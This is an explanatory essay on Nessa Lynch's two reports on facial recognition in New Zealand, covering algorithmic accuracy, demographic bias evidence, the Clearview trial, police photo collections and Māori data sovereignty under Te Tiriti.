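# Nessa Lynch on bias, accuracy and impacts on Māori of facial recognition in New Zealand

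## The two reports and the background to them

Nessa Lynch is a legal scholar who has co-written two reports on facial recognition technology (FRT) in New Zealand. FRT is software that turns an image of a face into a numerical template and compares it with stored templates. Lynch wrote the first report in 2020 with Liz Campbell, Joe Purshouse and Marcin Betkier, with a grant from the New Zealand Law Foundation. She wrote the second in 2021 with Andrew Chen, a computer systems engineer, for New Zealand Police. In both, she and her co-authors warned that software trained on overseas faces might make more mistakes with Māori, the Indigenous people of New Zealand, and that police use of FRT would fall disproportionately on Māori because police databases already hold so many of their images.

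Lynch's background is in criminal law. She studied at University College Cork, earned a doctorate at the University of Otago and taught at Victoria University of Wellington from 2008 to 2022, specialising in criminal procedure and youth justice. She also led a three-year project on the DNA that police collect from suspects and how long they keep it, and advised the Law Commission, the state's law reform body, on its review of the DNA legislation. She was a member and later chair of the government's Data Ethics Advisory Group, which advises public agencies on how they use data. According to University College Cork's staff profile, *Nessa Lynch*, she is now the university's Matheson Professor in Law, Innovation and Technology. She joined as Matheson Lecturer, an appointment the Law Society of Ireland announced in February 2024 in *FRT expert joins UCC School of Law*.

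### How the authors worked

The 2020 report, *Facial Recognition Technology in New Zealand*, by Lynch, Campbell and colleagues, covers use across the country, including by private companies, but focuses on use by the state. Among Lynch's co-authors, Campbell was a professor of criminal law at Monash University in Australia and sat on a British government ethics group for biometrics. Purshouse taught criminal law at the University of East Anglia. Betkier, a privacy lawyer at Victoria University of Wellington, had spent 15 years in the technology industry.

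The team surveyed the literature and existing uses of FRT, wrote an issues paper, and tested it at a workshop in Wellington in October 2019. Participants came from Police, the Privacy Commissioner's office, the Law Commission, several ministries, private firms and universities, and included Clare Garvie, who studies American police use of FRT at Georgetown University. The published list of institutions includes no Māori organisation, although some participants may have had relevant knowledge. Covid-19 slowed the work, and the report came out in late November 2020.

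Police announced the second study in April 2021 and gave Lynch and Chen six months. Their report, *Facial Recognition Technology*, deals only with policing and describes the position as of November 2021. They said they had "unfettered access" to relevant Police staff and documents. They interviewed people in twelve business areas, from the High Tech Crime Group to the privacy team, and asked each the same core questions: what FRT they used, who approved it, what decisions followed from its output, and how accurate it would have to be before they trusted it. They also met two companies, Auror and Safer Cities, that connect Police to other people's cameras. Interviewees then checked the draft for accuracy, and an internal Police group, an outside stakeholder group and Police's advisory panel on new technology commented on it.

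Interviews and internal documents are good evidence of what Police owned, used and planned, but poor evidence of how people experience having facial recognition used on them. Neither team ran its own accuracy tests. The terms of reference for the second study provided only that the researchers "may" speak with Indigenous experts about Te Tiriti and Indigenous data, after discussing it with Police. They did consult Karaitiana Taiuru, a specialist in Indigenous data ethics, and credited him with several of their points about facial tattoos and images of the dead.

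Lynch and Chen declared their outside roles. Lynch was interim chair of the Data Ethics Advisory Group, an observer on a cross-government biometrics group, and chair of an advisory group for a trial at Wellington Airport that used facial recognition in counting queues. Chen belonged to the Privacy Foundation, an advocacy group, and to a data science review board at Immigration New Zealand. They also said that neither of them is Māori and that their work could not replace genuine engagement with Māori communities.

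When the commission began, Lynch told RNZ (2021), the public broadcaster, that they were "two well-known independent researchers" and would tell the public of anything worrying, within the limits of confidentiality. Both authors later worked for Police, the organisation they had reviewed. Lynch held a senior leadership post there from 2022 to 2024 and now chairs its expert panel on emergent technologies. *Dr Andrew Chen*, a profile by Koi Tū, the Auckland research centre where Chen was a fellow, lists Chen as Police's chief advisor for technology assurance. These later jobs are relevant when weighing the 2021 report, even though neither author could have declared them at the time and their advice to hold off on live facial recognition would not have suited a police force eager to buy it.

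### From a face to a match

The process starts with an image, perhaps a passport photograph or a frame of CCTV footage. The software finds the face, then scales and rotates it into a standard position. An algorithm extracts the features that distinguish one person from another. A person could name some of these, such as the distance between the eyes, but Lynch and Chen explain that most are too complex to put into words. The resulting set of numbers is the template. The software compares two faces by computing a similarity score from their templates, and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold someone chose in advance.

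Verification compares one face with another. The SmartGate at a New Zealand airport checks whether the traveller is the person in the passport, and a phone checks whether the person holding it is its owner. Identification compares one face with many to find out who someone is or whether they are on a watchlist, the set of stored faces that a system searches for.

The software can go wrong in two ways. In a false match, it reports that images of two different people show the same person. In a false non-match, it fails to connect two images of one person. Raising the threshold cuts false matches and adds false non-matches; lowering it does the reverse. No setting removes both as long as some pairs of strangers score higher than some pairs of images of the same person. (In both reports the authors write of "sensitivity", which runs the other way: high sensitivity means a low threshold.)

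Which error matters more depends on the task. At a passport gate, a false non-match usually means a delay and a human check, while a false match could let an impostor through. In a police search, a false non-match means the police miss a suspect, and a false match can lead them to investigate an innocent person.

Searching a larger database also produces more false matches, because every extra face is another chance of one. If a system wrongly matches strangers at a rate *f* and searches *N* faces, the expected number of false matches is roughly *N* × *f*. Suppose *f* is one in 100,000. A single verification would then almost never produce a false match, but a search of 800,000 people, about the number whose photographs New Zealand Police held as offender records, would produce about eight. If a live camera scanned 10,000 passers-by against a watchlist of 500, it would make five million comparisons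 and raise about 50 false alerts. Operators of large systems therefore set stricter thresholds, and so miss more true matches.

Some systems return a ranked list of candidates instead of a yes or no. Police planned to limit the list, for example to the top twenty, and have trained examiners review it. If the twenty candidates are all different people, at least nineteen are not the person in the photograph, so a correct identification depends heavily on the examiner.

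Thresholds can also lead to unequal accuracy without anyone intending it, because an operator normally sets one threshold for everybody. If an algorithm tends to give higher scores to photographs of two different people when both are from a particular population, that population will have more false matches at the same threshold. A stricter threshold will reduce the number of false matches but may not close the gap between populations. Poor light, steep camera angles, masks and old photographs also make errors more likely, even with an algorithm that does well on passport pictures.

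FRT can also be live or retrospective. Live FRT scans people as they pass, usually in public, and compares them with a watchlist. Retrospective FRT searches existing images or footage. Police had bought a retrospective tool, BriefCam, to find a known face or vehicle in CCTV footage. New Zealand Police's *Assurance review of emergent technologies* (2020) estimated that it would cut the work on three months of footage from six weeks to two hours.

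The two reports differ on how much it matters whether facial recognition is used live or retrospectively. Lynch and colleagues thought both uses had a similar impact on individual and societal rights. A year later, Lynch and Chen rated retrospective use of lawfully obtained footage as medium risk and live use as high risk, because a live alert calls for a quick decision with less scrutiny and the system scans everyone in view.

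### Māori, Pacific communities and Te Tiriti

Māori made up about 16 per cent of New Zealand's population when Lynch and Chen wrote. Pacific communities, often called Pasifika in New Zealand sources, descend from the peoples of Samoa, Tonga, the Cook Islands and other island nations, and many families migrated to New Zealand in the second half of the twentieth century. Te Tiriti o Waitangi is the Māori text of the treaty that Māori chiefs and the British Crown first signed in February 1840. In it the chiefs granted the Crown *kāwanatanga*, or governance, and kept *tino rangatiratanga*, full chiefly authority, over their lands, villages and treasures. The Crown promised Māori its protection and the same rights as British subjects. In the English text the chiefs cede sovereignty, and New Zealanders have argued over the difference ever since. The Crown, including Police, owes duties to Māori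 as a treaty partner, and these apply to its use of facial recognition. Pacific communities may face similar errors and similar policing, but their claims rest on the general law of privacy and discrimination.

### What prompted the reports

The first project arose because no New Zealand statute dealt specifically with matching faces by software, or with the many images that police officers gather outside custody. The Privacy Act 2020 also gave biometric information no special category of protection. Other statutes covered police use of DNA and fingerprints, and the Policing Act 2008 governed photographs of people in custody, which Police must destroy if they decide not to charge the person or if the person is acquitted.

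Lynch (2020), in *Facial recognition technology is here. New Zealand's law is nowhere near ready*, used a British case to show what this meant. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident whose face South Wales Police had scanned in public, won his appeal in August 2020. The Court of Appeal held that the force's rules left officers too much discretion and that it had failed to assess whether its system could be biased. Lynch pointed out that Bridges relied on rights statutes with no direct equivalent in New Zealand, so a person there could not simply bring the same claim. When the 2020 report appeared, she told Victoria University of Wellington, in *Research raises human rights concerns as facial recognition technology use expands*, that the effects on human rights were "potentially extensive" if the gap stayed open.

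Police were meanwhile replacing their image system. In January 2018 they invited bids for a photo database that could compare facial images, including CCTV stills, with stored records of suspects, people under arrest, firearms licence holders and missing persons. DataWorks Plus, an American company, won the contract with software from the Japanese firm NEC. The tender listed ethnicity among 31 fields of information that the system had to supply, according to Biometric Update's *New Zealand police upgrade facial recognition system*. The trade outlet also reported that the system had to import CCTV feeds for real-time identification. Lynch and Chen later found no evidence that Police used live FRT or had formal plans to. Police described a narrower system to them, with searches run only on formal request by a central biometrics office that then had five examiners. Police had planned to launch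 in September 2020 but were still writing the operating rules when the 2021 report was published.

The second report arose from a police trial of Clearview AI. The American company had copied around three billion face images from social media and other websites, without asking the people in them, and sold police forces the means to search them. The New Zealand police's high tech crime unit contacted the company in January 2020 and tested the product in February and March. RNZ's *Police trialled facial recognition tech without clearance* (2020) made the trial public that May and reported that neither the Police Commissioner nor the Privacy Commissioner had known about it.

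Police accounts of the test differ slightly. A senior officer told RNZ, in *Police searched for suspects in unapproved trial of facial recognition tech* (2020), that staff had run about 150 searches on police volunteers and about 30 on around five suspects. The only match was a person whose photograph was already in the media. The internal review that July counted 133 searches using volunteers and other available images, plus 49 on real case data, and New Zealand Police recorded no positive results from the 49. The totals are nearly the same, so police may have sorted the searches differently in each account.

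The test described as "unapproved" had the backing of an internal governance group, and the unit had consulted Police's legal and privacy staff. But IPCA's *Use of emergent technologies* (2020), a summary from the independent authority that oversees Police, confirmed that the Police Executive had not approved the test and that nobody had consulted the Privacy Commissioner or the Government Chief Data Steward.

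Emails released to RNZ showed that during the trial officers had submitted images of wanted people who looked to them "to be of Māori or Polynesian ethnicity", along with some Irish roofing contractors. The senior officer said that they wanted, in part, to see whether the software struggled with people who were not European, and that the test "confirmed it didn't work". But the test could not have confirmed much about bias, because a search can succeed only if the person is in the database. Chen told RNZ at the time that Clearview drew largely on American sources. With five suspects and a collection that probably held few New Zealanders of any background, the searches were likely to fail whatever the suspects' ethnicity. Lynch and colleagues made the same point and warned that a company that filled the gap with local images could get much better results.

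By then the 2020 project was well under way and had held its workshop months earlier, so the Clearview trial made that report more urgent but did not cause it. The 2021 report came out of the programme of work on new technology that Police set up after the trial became public.

The argument about facial recognition and Māori involves three separate questions. The first is whether the technology makes more errors on some faces than on others, which testing can answer for a given algorithm, threshold and kind of image. The second is who is exposed to the technology even when it works. That depends on whose photographs Police hold and where the cameras point, and better software may add to the burden. Lynch and Chen expected that if engineers overcame bias, the harm could shift towards over-surveillance. Chen has also argued, in the Policing Insight interview *Dr Andrew Chen*, that the debate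 puts too much emphasis on bias as the source of the problem. The third question is who has the authority to decide whether Police may build and search a collection of Māori faces at all, which would remain unresolved even if the technology made no errors.

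## How accurately facial recognition works on Māori and Pacific faces

Lynch and Chen searched the literature in 2021 and found no study of how accurately facial recognition works on Māori or Pacific faces. The 2020 team cited none either. Both teams therefore relied on tests on other populations, mainly a 2019 study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. NIST tests algorithms that developers submit to it.

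### What NIST found in 2019

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four US government collections: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. The mugshot records included each person's race. For the other collections, the researchers used country of birth as a stand-in for race and included only people born in 24 countries with little long-distance immigration. They applied one fixed threshold to everybody and counted false matches and false non-matches separately.

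False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In the good-quality application photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common among Eastern Europeans. They were two to five times as common among women as among men. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rate.

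Several algorithms developed in China were exceptions to the pattern. They made few false matches on East Asian faces, sometimes fewer than on white faces. Grother and colleagues used a developer's location as a rough guide to whose faces its algorithm was trained on, so the exception suggests that training data explains at least part of the gap. However, they did not test causes or try to relate errors to skin tone.

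Both New Zealand teams highlighted NIST's one-to-many result, in which African-American women had higher rates of false matches. According to the announcement reproduced by Price (2019) in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, that test used a single FBI collection of 1.6 million mugshots. Lynch and Chen described a Michigan man whom police arrested and held overnight after a false match. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by March 2026.

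Some one-to-many algorithms showed no detectable gap in false matches. Grother and colleagues listed with these an algorithm from NEC, the company whose software New Zealand Police had bought, and rated it the most accurate they had tested on many measures. The New Zealand teams wrote only that some algorithms did much better than others. The NEC result is a reason not to assume the worst of the police system, but it doesn't show that the system is free of such a gap, because NIST used American photographs and tested a prototype that may differ from the version Police bought.

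NIST reported no result for Pacific Islanders in the study's summaries, though one would have been more relevant than the evidence above. The racial groups for mugshots in those summaries are white, African American, Asian and American Indian. The American Indian figure is a poor substitute because an algorithm's accuracy can differ between two Indigenous peoples.

### The step to New Zealand

Lynch and colleagues wrote that algorithms trained on overseas faces raised concern about accuracy for New Zealanders, particularly those of Māori descent. A year later, Lynch and Chen wrote that because the software had made more errors on "darker skin tones" elsewhere, it was "logical" that it might also do so on Māori and Pacific faces. Their one piece of local evidence came from the Department of Internal Affairs, which issues passports. In 2019 tests of an online identity service, the department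 had noted a higher false non-match rate for "medium skin tone users".

The part of the argument about training data is sound. If algorithms do better on the kinds of faces their developers had available, they may be less accurate for a small population on the other side of the world. The part about skin tone is weaker, because Black people had the lowest false non-match rate of any group in NIST's mugshots, and East Asians were among those with the most false matches in the application photographs. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the agency's running summary of this work, attributes false non-matches largely to poor photography, such as underexposing dark skin. It attributes differences in false matches, which appear even in good photographs, to the algorithm itself.

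The Internal Affairs note is consistent with that account, but it covers only false non-matches, which lock people out of a service. The fear about policing is about false matches. "Medium skin tone" is also a loose proxy for ethnicity, since it includes many people who are not Māori and excludes many who are.

Both teams also cited *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, as evidence that facial recognition performs unequally. *Gender Shades* tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. NIST had warned in 2019 against using such results to judge face recognition, which works differently.

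The authors had good grounds to expect an accuracy gap of unknown size and to ask for local testing. They did not have enough evidence to conclude that any particular system makes more errors on Māori, and they mostly avoided claiming this by using cautious wording ("may produce more errors").

Lynch and Chen thought a shortage of local datasets had probably held research back. But RNZ (2021) reported that Internal Affairs had photographs of 400,000 people, which it used to compare passport systems in 2017. It checked accuracy by age and gender but not by ethnicity, which would also have required knowing each person's ethnicity. In a June 2023 memo published by Te Ao Māori News' *biased against maori government admits using facial recognition without knowing its flaws* (2023), the department's managers still wrote of "unanswered questions" about demographic differences in technology they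 had used for years.

### Moko

Only facial tattooing distinguishes Māori from every population NIST tested. Both teams quoted Karaitiana Taiuru's warning that developers would not have trained their systems on tā moko or moko kauae, so nobody knew how the software would perform on them. Both also cited a 2010 study by Heather Buttle and Julie East, *Traditional facial tattoos disrupt face recognition processes*.

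Buttle and East added spiral patterns like those of moko to photographs of faces, and found that human viewers did little better than chance at recognising someone they had first seen without the pattern. Software, which the study did not test, may respond quite differently. The closest parallel for software would be a person who receives a moko after their passport photograph was taken. The likely error in that case is a false non-match, where the system fails to match the person to their own photograph.

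In *Māori Cultural considerations with Facial Recognition Technology in New Zealand*, a response to the 2020 report, Taiuru also raised the opposite error, expecting that systems would fail to tell one moko from another and so identify the wrong wearer. Sisters who wear the same moko kauae are an obvious case. NIST finds that false matches come mainly from real likeness between faces, and sisters may look alike before either has a tattoo. A shared design would add to the likeness only if the algorithm drew on it, and Taiuru noted that some systems do not recognise facial tattoos at all.

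Neither New Zealand team cited a test of the software on faces with moko, so it is unknown how much moko affects accuracy, or even whether it raises or lowers it. A test would need a collection of images of such faces, which raises technical questions and questions of cultural authority.

### Was the bias disappearing?

In their 2021 report, however, Lynch and Chen wrote that recent NIST studies suggested that "ethnic and gender bias is disappearing in commercial FRT systems", though some researchers doubted the results. Their footnote cites a news article from January 2019, eleven months before NIST published its demographic study. In that study, NIST found demographic gaps in most of the algorithms it tested, and Lynch and Chen described those gaps on the next page. They may have meant the footnote to support only the doubts, but then the claim that bias is disappearing has no source.

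Newer results do not support the remark as a general claim. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes one-to-many searches of a gallery of stored faces from about 350,000 people. NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2 per cent of searches for Eastern European women who were not in the gallery would return a false match. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times higher, while with another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

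Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the gallery, which held more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women and so gave the software more chances to make a mistake. After adjusting for that, the gap per comparison is still well over 50-fold. One-to-one algorithms can be just as uneven. In one NIST example, the false match rate was about one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

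For the groups NIST examines, bias has become small in some algorithms but remains very large in others. NIST's one-to-many test covers people born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia, but still has no Pacific group.

### The Identity Check test

New Zealand got its first local evidence in 2024. Identity Check, a government service, lets people prove who they are online by sending a selfie, which software from the company Daon compares with their passport or driver's licence photograph. The Ministry of Social Development, which pays benefits, began using it in November 2023. RNZ (2023) reported that the ministry, in its own assessment, cited a 10 per cent false non-match rate from American tests and limited local ones, and accepted the risk that Māori and Pacific users would find the service harder to use.

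Internal Affairs then commissioned BixeLab, an accredited Australian laboratory, to test it. RNZ (2024) described this as the first test of bias in face-matching algorithms among New Zealand ethnic groups. The volunteers were 148 department staff, of whom 42 were Māori, 16 were Pacific and 90 were others, according to the Department of Internal Affairs' *Identity Check Bias Evaluation*. The results below come from BixeLab's full report, *Identity Check Bias Evaluation* (2024).

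| Check | Result | Difference between ethnic groups |
|---|---|---|
| Liveness: is this a real person in front of the camera? | 21 of 162 attempts failed, but everyone passed within three tries | None significant |
| Selfie against another selfie from the same session | One person failed, a man who was neither Māori nor Pacific | None significant |
| Selfie against the person's own passport photograph | 2 false non-matches in 220 comparisons (0.9%) | None significant |
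| Selfie against other people's passport photographs | 123 false matches in 140,140 comparisons (0.09%) | More false matches for Māori and Pacific volunteers |

BixeLab concluded that there were "no significant disparities" at the current threshold, and Internal Affairs announced "no evidence of significant bias". The figures give these conclusions some support for genuine users trying to get in, but none for false matches. In BixeLab's own statistical test, the probability of seeing such a large difference in false matches by chance, if ethnicity made no difference, was about 5 in 10<sup>44</sup>. Higher false match rates make it easier for an impostor to pass as somebody else, and the victim could well be Māori. They do not inconvenience the person using the service, which may be why BixeLab stressed "usability".

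The size of the gap is harder to establish. BixeLab called the error rates "slightly higher" for Māori and Pacific volunteers but gave no rate for each group. The tiny probability also overstates the certainty, because each selfie went into 637 comparisons, and one unusual selfie could produce many false matches. The overall rate of 0.09 per cent probably understates the risk from a well-chosen impostor. BixeLab compared every selfie with everyone else's passport photograph, so most pairs differed in age, sex or ethnicity. An American government study cited by Grother and colleagues found that using impostors of the same age, sex and ethnicity raised false matches about a hundredfold.

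Internal Affairs reviewed the images and attributed part of the difference to blur, shadows and awkward angles. That may be right, but NIST found gaps in false matches even in good photographs. Image quality also would not explain why poor images affected Māori and Pacific volunteers more. BixeLab recommended further investigation.

The sample was also small. BixeLab's own standard for measuring matching accuracy with 95 per cent confidence was 245 people. It argued that 148 were enough to compare groups, but a test on a small group can miss a serious problem even if it records no errors. A system that makes no errors on 50 people could plausibly have a true error rate as high as 6 per cent, because at that rate the chance of 50 successes in a row, (1 − 0.06)<sup>50</sup>, is still about 5 per cent. Dividing three by the number of people tested gives approximately the same upper limit.

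No volunteer ultimately failed the liveness check, but by the same calculation the true failure rate could be as high as about 7 per cent for Māori and 17 per cent for Pacific people. These figures are upper limits, and the real rates may be close to zero.

Taiuru rejected the test as too limited. In RNZ's *AI expert concerned 'no Māori with moko' used in DIA facial recognition* (2024), he objected to the number of people tested, and to the fact that all were staff volunteers and none had moko. BixeLab's plan had recommended that wearers of tā moko make up 10 to 30 per cent of the group. Taiuru asked how a moko would affect the software if shadows could confuse it. He wanted a trial with people from the community, since "not all Māori look the same", and thought Internal Affairs should be less involved in testing a product it was keen to spread. He added that an overseas laboratory might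 miss local cultural nuances.

The objections about moko and numbers are hard to answer, and BixeLab listed both among the test's constraints. The objection about staff is also reasonable. People who work for the department that runs the service may be more at ease with it than the public, and two-thirds of them were women. Internal Affairs replied that the test was "just one step" and that it intended to do more studies and work more with Māori and the wider community, but it did not address his points one by one in that reply.

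### From a selfie to a live search

Even a much larger selfie test would reveal little about how accurately a live camera recognises faces in a crowd. Unlike someone walking past a camera, an Identity Check user wants the software to succeed, faces the phone, follows instructions about lighting and gets three tries. The software may also differ, since BixeLab tested Daon's and Police had bought NEC's.

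The number of comparisons matters even more. Identity Check's false match rate of 0.09 per cent means about one error in 1,140 comparisons, which is tolerable when each user is compared with one photograph. If the same software and threshold were used to compare each passer-by with a watchlist of 500, about a third of innocent people would set off a false alert. A live system would need a stricter threshold, at which BixeLab's results for each group would no longer apply. Some one-to-many systems do not work by making a series of one-to-one comparisons, and NIST advises testing those separately.

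Some police searches return a fixed number of candidates, such as the top twenty that New Zealand Police planned. Grother and colleagues considered differences between demographic groups in the algorithm's false match rate immaterial for these searches, because they return the same number of candidates whoever the person is. They did not test the human examiners these searches depend on.

In a live search, the risk of a false match also depends on who is on the watchlist. False matches happen mostly between people of the same group, so a person is more likely to be falsely matched when the watchlist contains more people from their group. In an example from NIST, a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the software falsely matches two women 100 times as often as two men. A thousand searches for women who are not in the gallery then produce about 200 false matches, compared with 8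 for a thousand searches for men who are not in it.

The same arithmetic applies even when an algorithm performs equally well on every group. If false matches occur only within groups, as NIST assumes for simplicity, raising the Māori share of a watchlist from 16 per cent, their share of the population, to 50 per cent would roughly triple a Māori passer-by's chance of a false alert.

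## Police records, Te Tiriti and control of Māori facial data

Lynch and Chen expected that over-surveillance might replace bias as the main harm once the software improved. Most people are poor at matching unfamiliar faces, and even forensic examiners and "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at it, are only as accurate as the software. An accurate system could therefore find many people whom officers would have missed. But it can only find people whose photographs it has to search, so whom it finds depends largely on whose photographs Police keep.

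### Who is in police records

Both reports use figures that a government justice reform programme published in May 2019. Māori were about 16 per cent of the population but 38 per cent of the people Police proceeded against and 42 per cent of those convicted. Per head, the Māori conviction rate was about 3.8 times everyone else's ((42 ÷ 58) ÷ (16 ÷ 84)).

| Stage | Māori share | Māori rate per head, compared with everyone else |
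|---|---|---|
| Proceeded against by Police | 38% | 3.2 times |
| Convicted | 42% | 3.8 times |
| In prison | 51% | 5.5 times |

*The Dilemma of Digital Colonialism* (Morris, 2023) gives a later, higher prison figure. Citing Department of Corrections statistics for September 2022, it puts Māori at 56 per cent of prisoners and 16.5 per cent of the population, which means they were imprisoned at about 6.4 times the rate of everyone else.

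These are crude rates. The Māori population is younger than the rest of the population, and police arrest young people more often than old people, so age probably explains some of the gap. Both reports also cite the effects of colonialism, a largely monocultural justice system, bias in decision-making and the greater number of adverse events in Māori lives, but don't estimate how much each contributes. Knowing this matters a great deal for reforming the justice system, but less for predicting whose faces Police will be able to search, because an arrest can produce a photograph whether it followed from an offence, an officer's bias or both.

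### From arrest to alert

Police may keep a custody photograph after a conviction and after some other outcomes, including diversion, a discharge without conviction and certain Youth Court orders. The law requires them to destroy all other custody photographs, but Lynch and colleagues noted that nobody outside Police checked whether they did.

The new image system was due to hold photographs of about 245,000 firearms licence holders and 1.85 million offender photographs, with about 50,000 more offender records added each year. If Police ever adopted live FRT, they could draw watchlists from the same collection. Police would then send an officer to anyone who triggered an alert. The officer might question or arrest that person and could add another photograph or intelligence note to the files, making a further match more likely.

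Only part of this chain existed in 2021, when Police had no live FRT. Lynch and Chen also found that Police kept facial images in separate collections, with little or no ability to search them together. Lynch and Chen treated merging the collections as a risk to manage.

FRT software compares passers-by with a watchlist, but people decide who goes on the list and where to put the camera. Supporters sometimes argue that the software is more objective than an officer because it doesn't see race, which both reports describe as a truism that hides a danger. Lynch and colleagues warned of watchlists with disproportionate numbers of people from ethnic minorities, and of cameras aimed at the neighbourhoods and events where those minorities gather.

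Neither team could say how disproportionate the New Zealand police collection is, because they found no ethnic breakdown of the images. They reasoned that Māori were considerably over-represented in the police DNA database and that the rate for photographs was probably similar. It is reasonable to infer that Māori are over-represented in the photographs too, since both collections draw heavily on people who have been through the justice system, but the size of the disparity is less certain. Different rules govern the collection of DNA and photographs, and the image system also includes firearms licence holders, whose ethnic make-up may be quite different. Lynch and Chen also wrote of the issues that might arise if Police amassed a collection of "predominantly Māori faces", which goes further than their figures, since about two-fifths of offender photographs show Māori if they follow the pattern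 of convictions.

### Photographs of young people in the street

Police also photograph people who are not in custody. Officers told Lynch and Chen that they attached these photos to files in the national intelligence database. They said they sometimes emailed the photos to themselves first because the police mobile app limited how many they could upload. Other photos stayed on officers' work phones, where Police could not access them centrally.

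In December 2020 RNZ reported that police officers had been stopping young people to photograph them. In some of the reported incidents, in Wairarapa that August, officers photographed young Māori whom they did not suspect of any offence and who had not given informed consent. The Privacy Commissioner and the Independent Police Conduct Authority opened a joint inquiry.

The inquiry was still under way when Lynch and Chen finished their report. They called the practice stigmatising, particularly because the children were Indigenous, but described it as "permissible under the common law". According to Morris, the inquiry found in September 2022 that officers had taken photographs of young Māori unlawfully, breaching the Privacy Act 1993 and the Oranga Tamariki Act, which governs child welfare and youth justice. Police had also kept duplicates and had no proper policy on storing photographs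 on mobile devices. The statement about the common law was therefore at best incomplete, because an officer may be as free as anyone else to take a picture in a public street and still break a statute by collecting and keeping it.

The inquiry also produced an ethnic breakdown like the one the earlier authors had looked for, but of different images. Of the photographs attached to police intelligence notes since 2018, 45 per cent were of Māori and 10 per cent of Pacific people. Per head, Police had attached photographs of Māori at about four times the rate for everyone else. This doesn't confirm the guess about offender photographs, but it suggests that the imbalance extends beyond people who have been convicted.

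New Zealand's youth justice law aims to let young people who meet their obligations leave the system without a permanent record. Lynch and Chen found much less guidance on how long Police could keep intelligence photographs than on how long they could keep formal custody photographs, so a teenager who had never been charged could stay in Police files longer than one who had been through the Youth Court.

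### The effect of a skewed watchlist

A watchlist with more Māori faces raises the risk of false alerts for Māori, even if some false matches occur between people of different groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a live camera compares each passer-by with 1,000 faces. It falsely matches people from the same group once in 100,000 comparisons, and people from different groups once in 1,000,000. The algorithm has these same two error rates for every group.

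If 160 of the 1,000 faces are Māori, in line with the population, the expected number of false alerts for a Māori passer-by who is not on the list is

160 × 1/100,000 + 840 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.00244,

or about 2.4 for every 1,000 such people. If 420 of the faces are Māori, in line with convictions, it becomes

420 × 1/100,000 + 580 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.00478,

or about 4.8 per 1,000. False alerts for Māori have nearly doubled and the software hasn't changed.

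Māori would not necessarily get more false alerts than other people. If everyone else formed a single group, they would have about 6.2 per 1,000 with the second list, because 580 of the faces would be theirs. But they include several populations that the software would seldom confuse with one another, so the figure for each would be lower. If the algorithm also tended to make more errors on Māori faces, the Māori figure would be higher than 4.8.

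More accurate software would not remove the disparity in correct alerts. Māori are 3.8 times as likely as everyone else to be on the second list, so even a system that made no mistakes would flag them at 3.8 times the rate, assuming they passed the camera equally often. Putting the camera in a largely Māori neighbourhood would widen the difference.

Whether this counts as a harm depends on why people are on the list. Lynch and colleagues accepted that people whose offending has been proved must generally expect Police to store data about it. Few people would object to a camera that found someone wanted for a serious assault. Alerts for old or minor offences are much harder to defend, as are alerts for someone listed because an officer once photographed them in the street.

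### What Te Tiriti requires

So far the argument is about unequal treatment, and any over-policed minority could make it. The argument from Te Tiriti is also about who makes the decisions. Lynch and colleagues named four Treaty principles (active protection, equity, rangatiratanga and partnership) and took them to support "an active role in all governance decisions" for Māori. They didn't explain what each principle would require of facial recognition, but the principles' general meanings suggest an answer.

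Active protection obliges the Crown to take positive steps to safeguard Māori interests, which would include testing software on Māori faces before relying on it. Equity requires fairness between Māori and others, which Police could hardly show without knowing the ethnic make-up of their image database. Rangatiratanga is the authority that the chiefs kept in 1840, and on a broad reading it covers collections of images of Māori faces. Partnership means acting in good faith and involving Māori while a decision is still open, before Police sign a contract.

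Consultation may satisfy a modest reading of partnership, but authority normally includes the power to refuse. Both reports recommend consultation and Māori members on oversight bodies, but not a veto. Even these steps would have been a change. In the documents on new technology that Police had released, both teams found "little evidence" of attention to Treaty principles or to the likely effect on Māori, although Lynch and Chen noted that the police expert panel had raised the subject.

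Te Tiriti has limited force in court. In the Te Heuheu case of 1941, the Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court, held that judges could enforce Treaty rights only where Parliament had written them into statute. That remains the general rule, although judges also use the Treaty to interpret legislation and have treated it as relevant to some official decisions. The Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates claims that the Crown has breached the Treaty, can usually only recommend a remedy. No statute dealt specifically with police face matching when the two reports came out, so Parliament had not attached a Treaty duty to it.

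Other commitments were even weaker. Police had signed the Algorithm Charter, a voluntary set of government standards that includes Treaty partnership, but Lynch and colleagues pointed out that it offers no remedy when an agency fails to comply. They also cited the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, whose articles on self-determination support Indigenous control of data. New Zealand endorsed the declaration after first voting against it, but it isn't binding.

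### Authority over Māori faces

Te Mana Raraunga, a network of Māori scholars and practitioners founded in 2016, has done most to work out what Māori authority over data would involve. Lynch and colleagues summarise its approach in five principles:

- *Rangatiratanga* (authority) is an inherent right to control data and make decisions about it.
- *Whakapapa* (relationships) means that data has a genealogy. Those who collect it should use categories that put Māori needs first, and should protect against future harm.
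- *Kotahitanga* (collective benefit) requires a balance between individual and collective rights, data systems designed to benefit Māori, and accountability to the people the data came from.
- *Manaakitanga* (reciprocity) calls for uses that uphold dignity and avoid stigma and blame, on the basis of free, prior and informed consent.
- *Kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) means storing and transferring data so that Māori can look after it according to their own customs and decide who has access.

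Morris, describing the network's charter, counts six principles and includes *whanaungatanga*, or kinship and its obligations.

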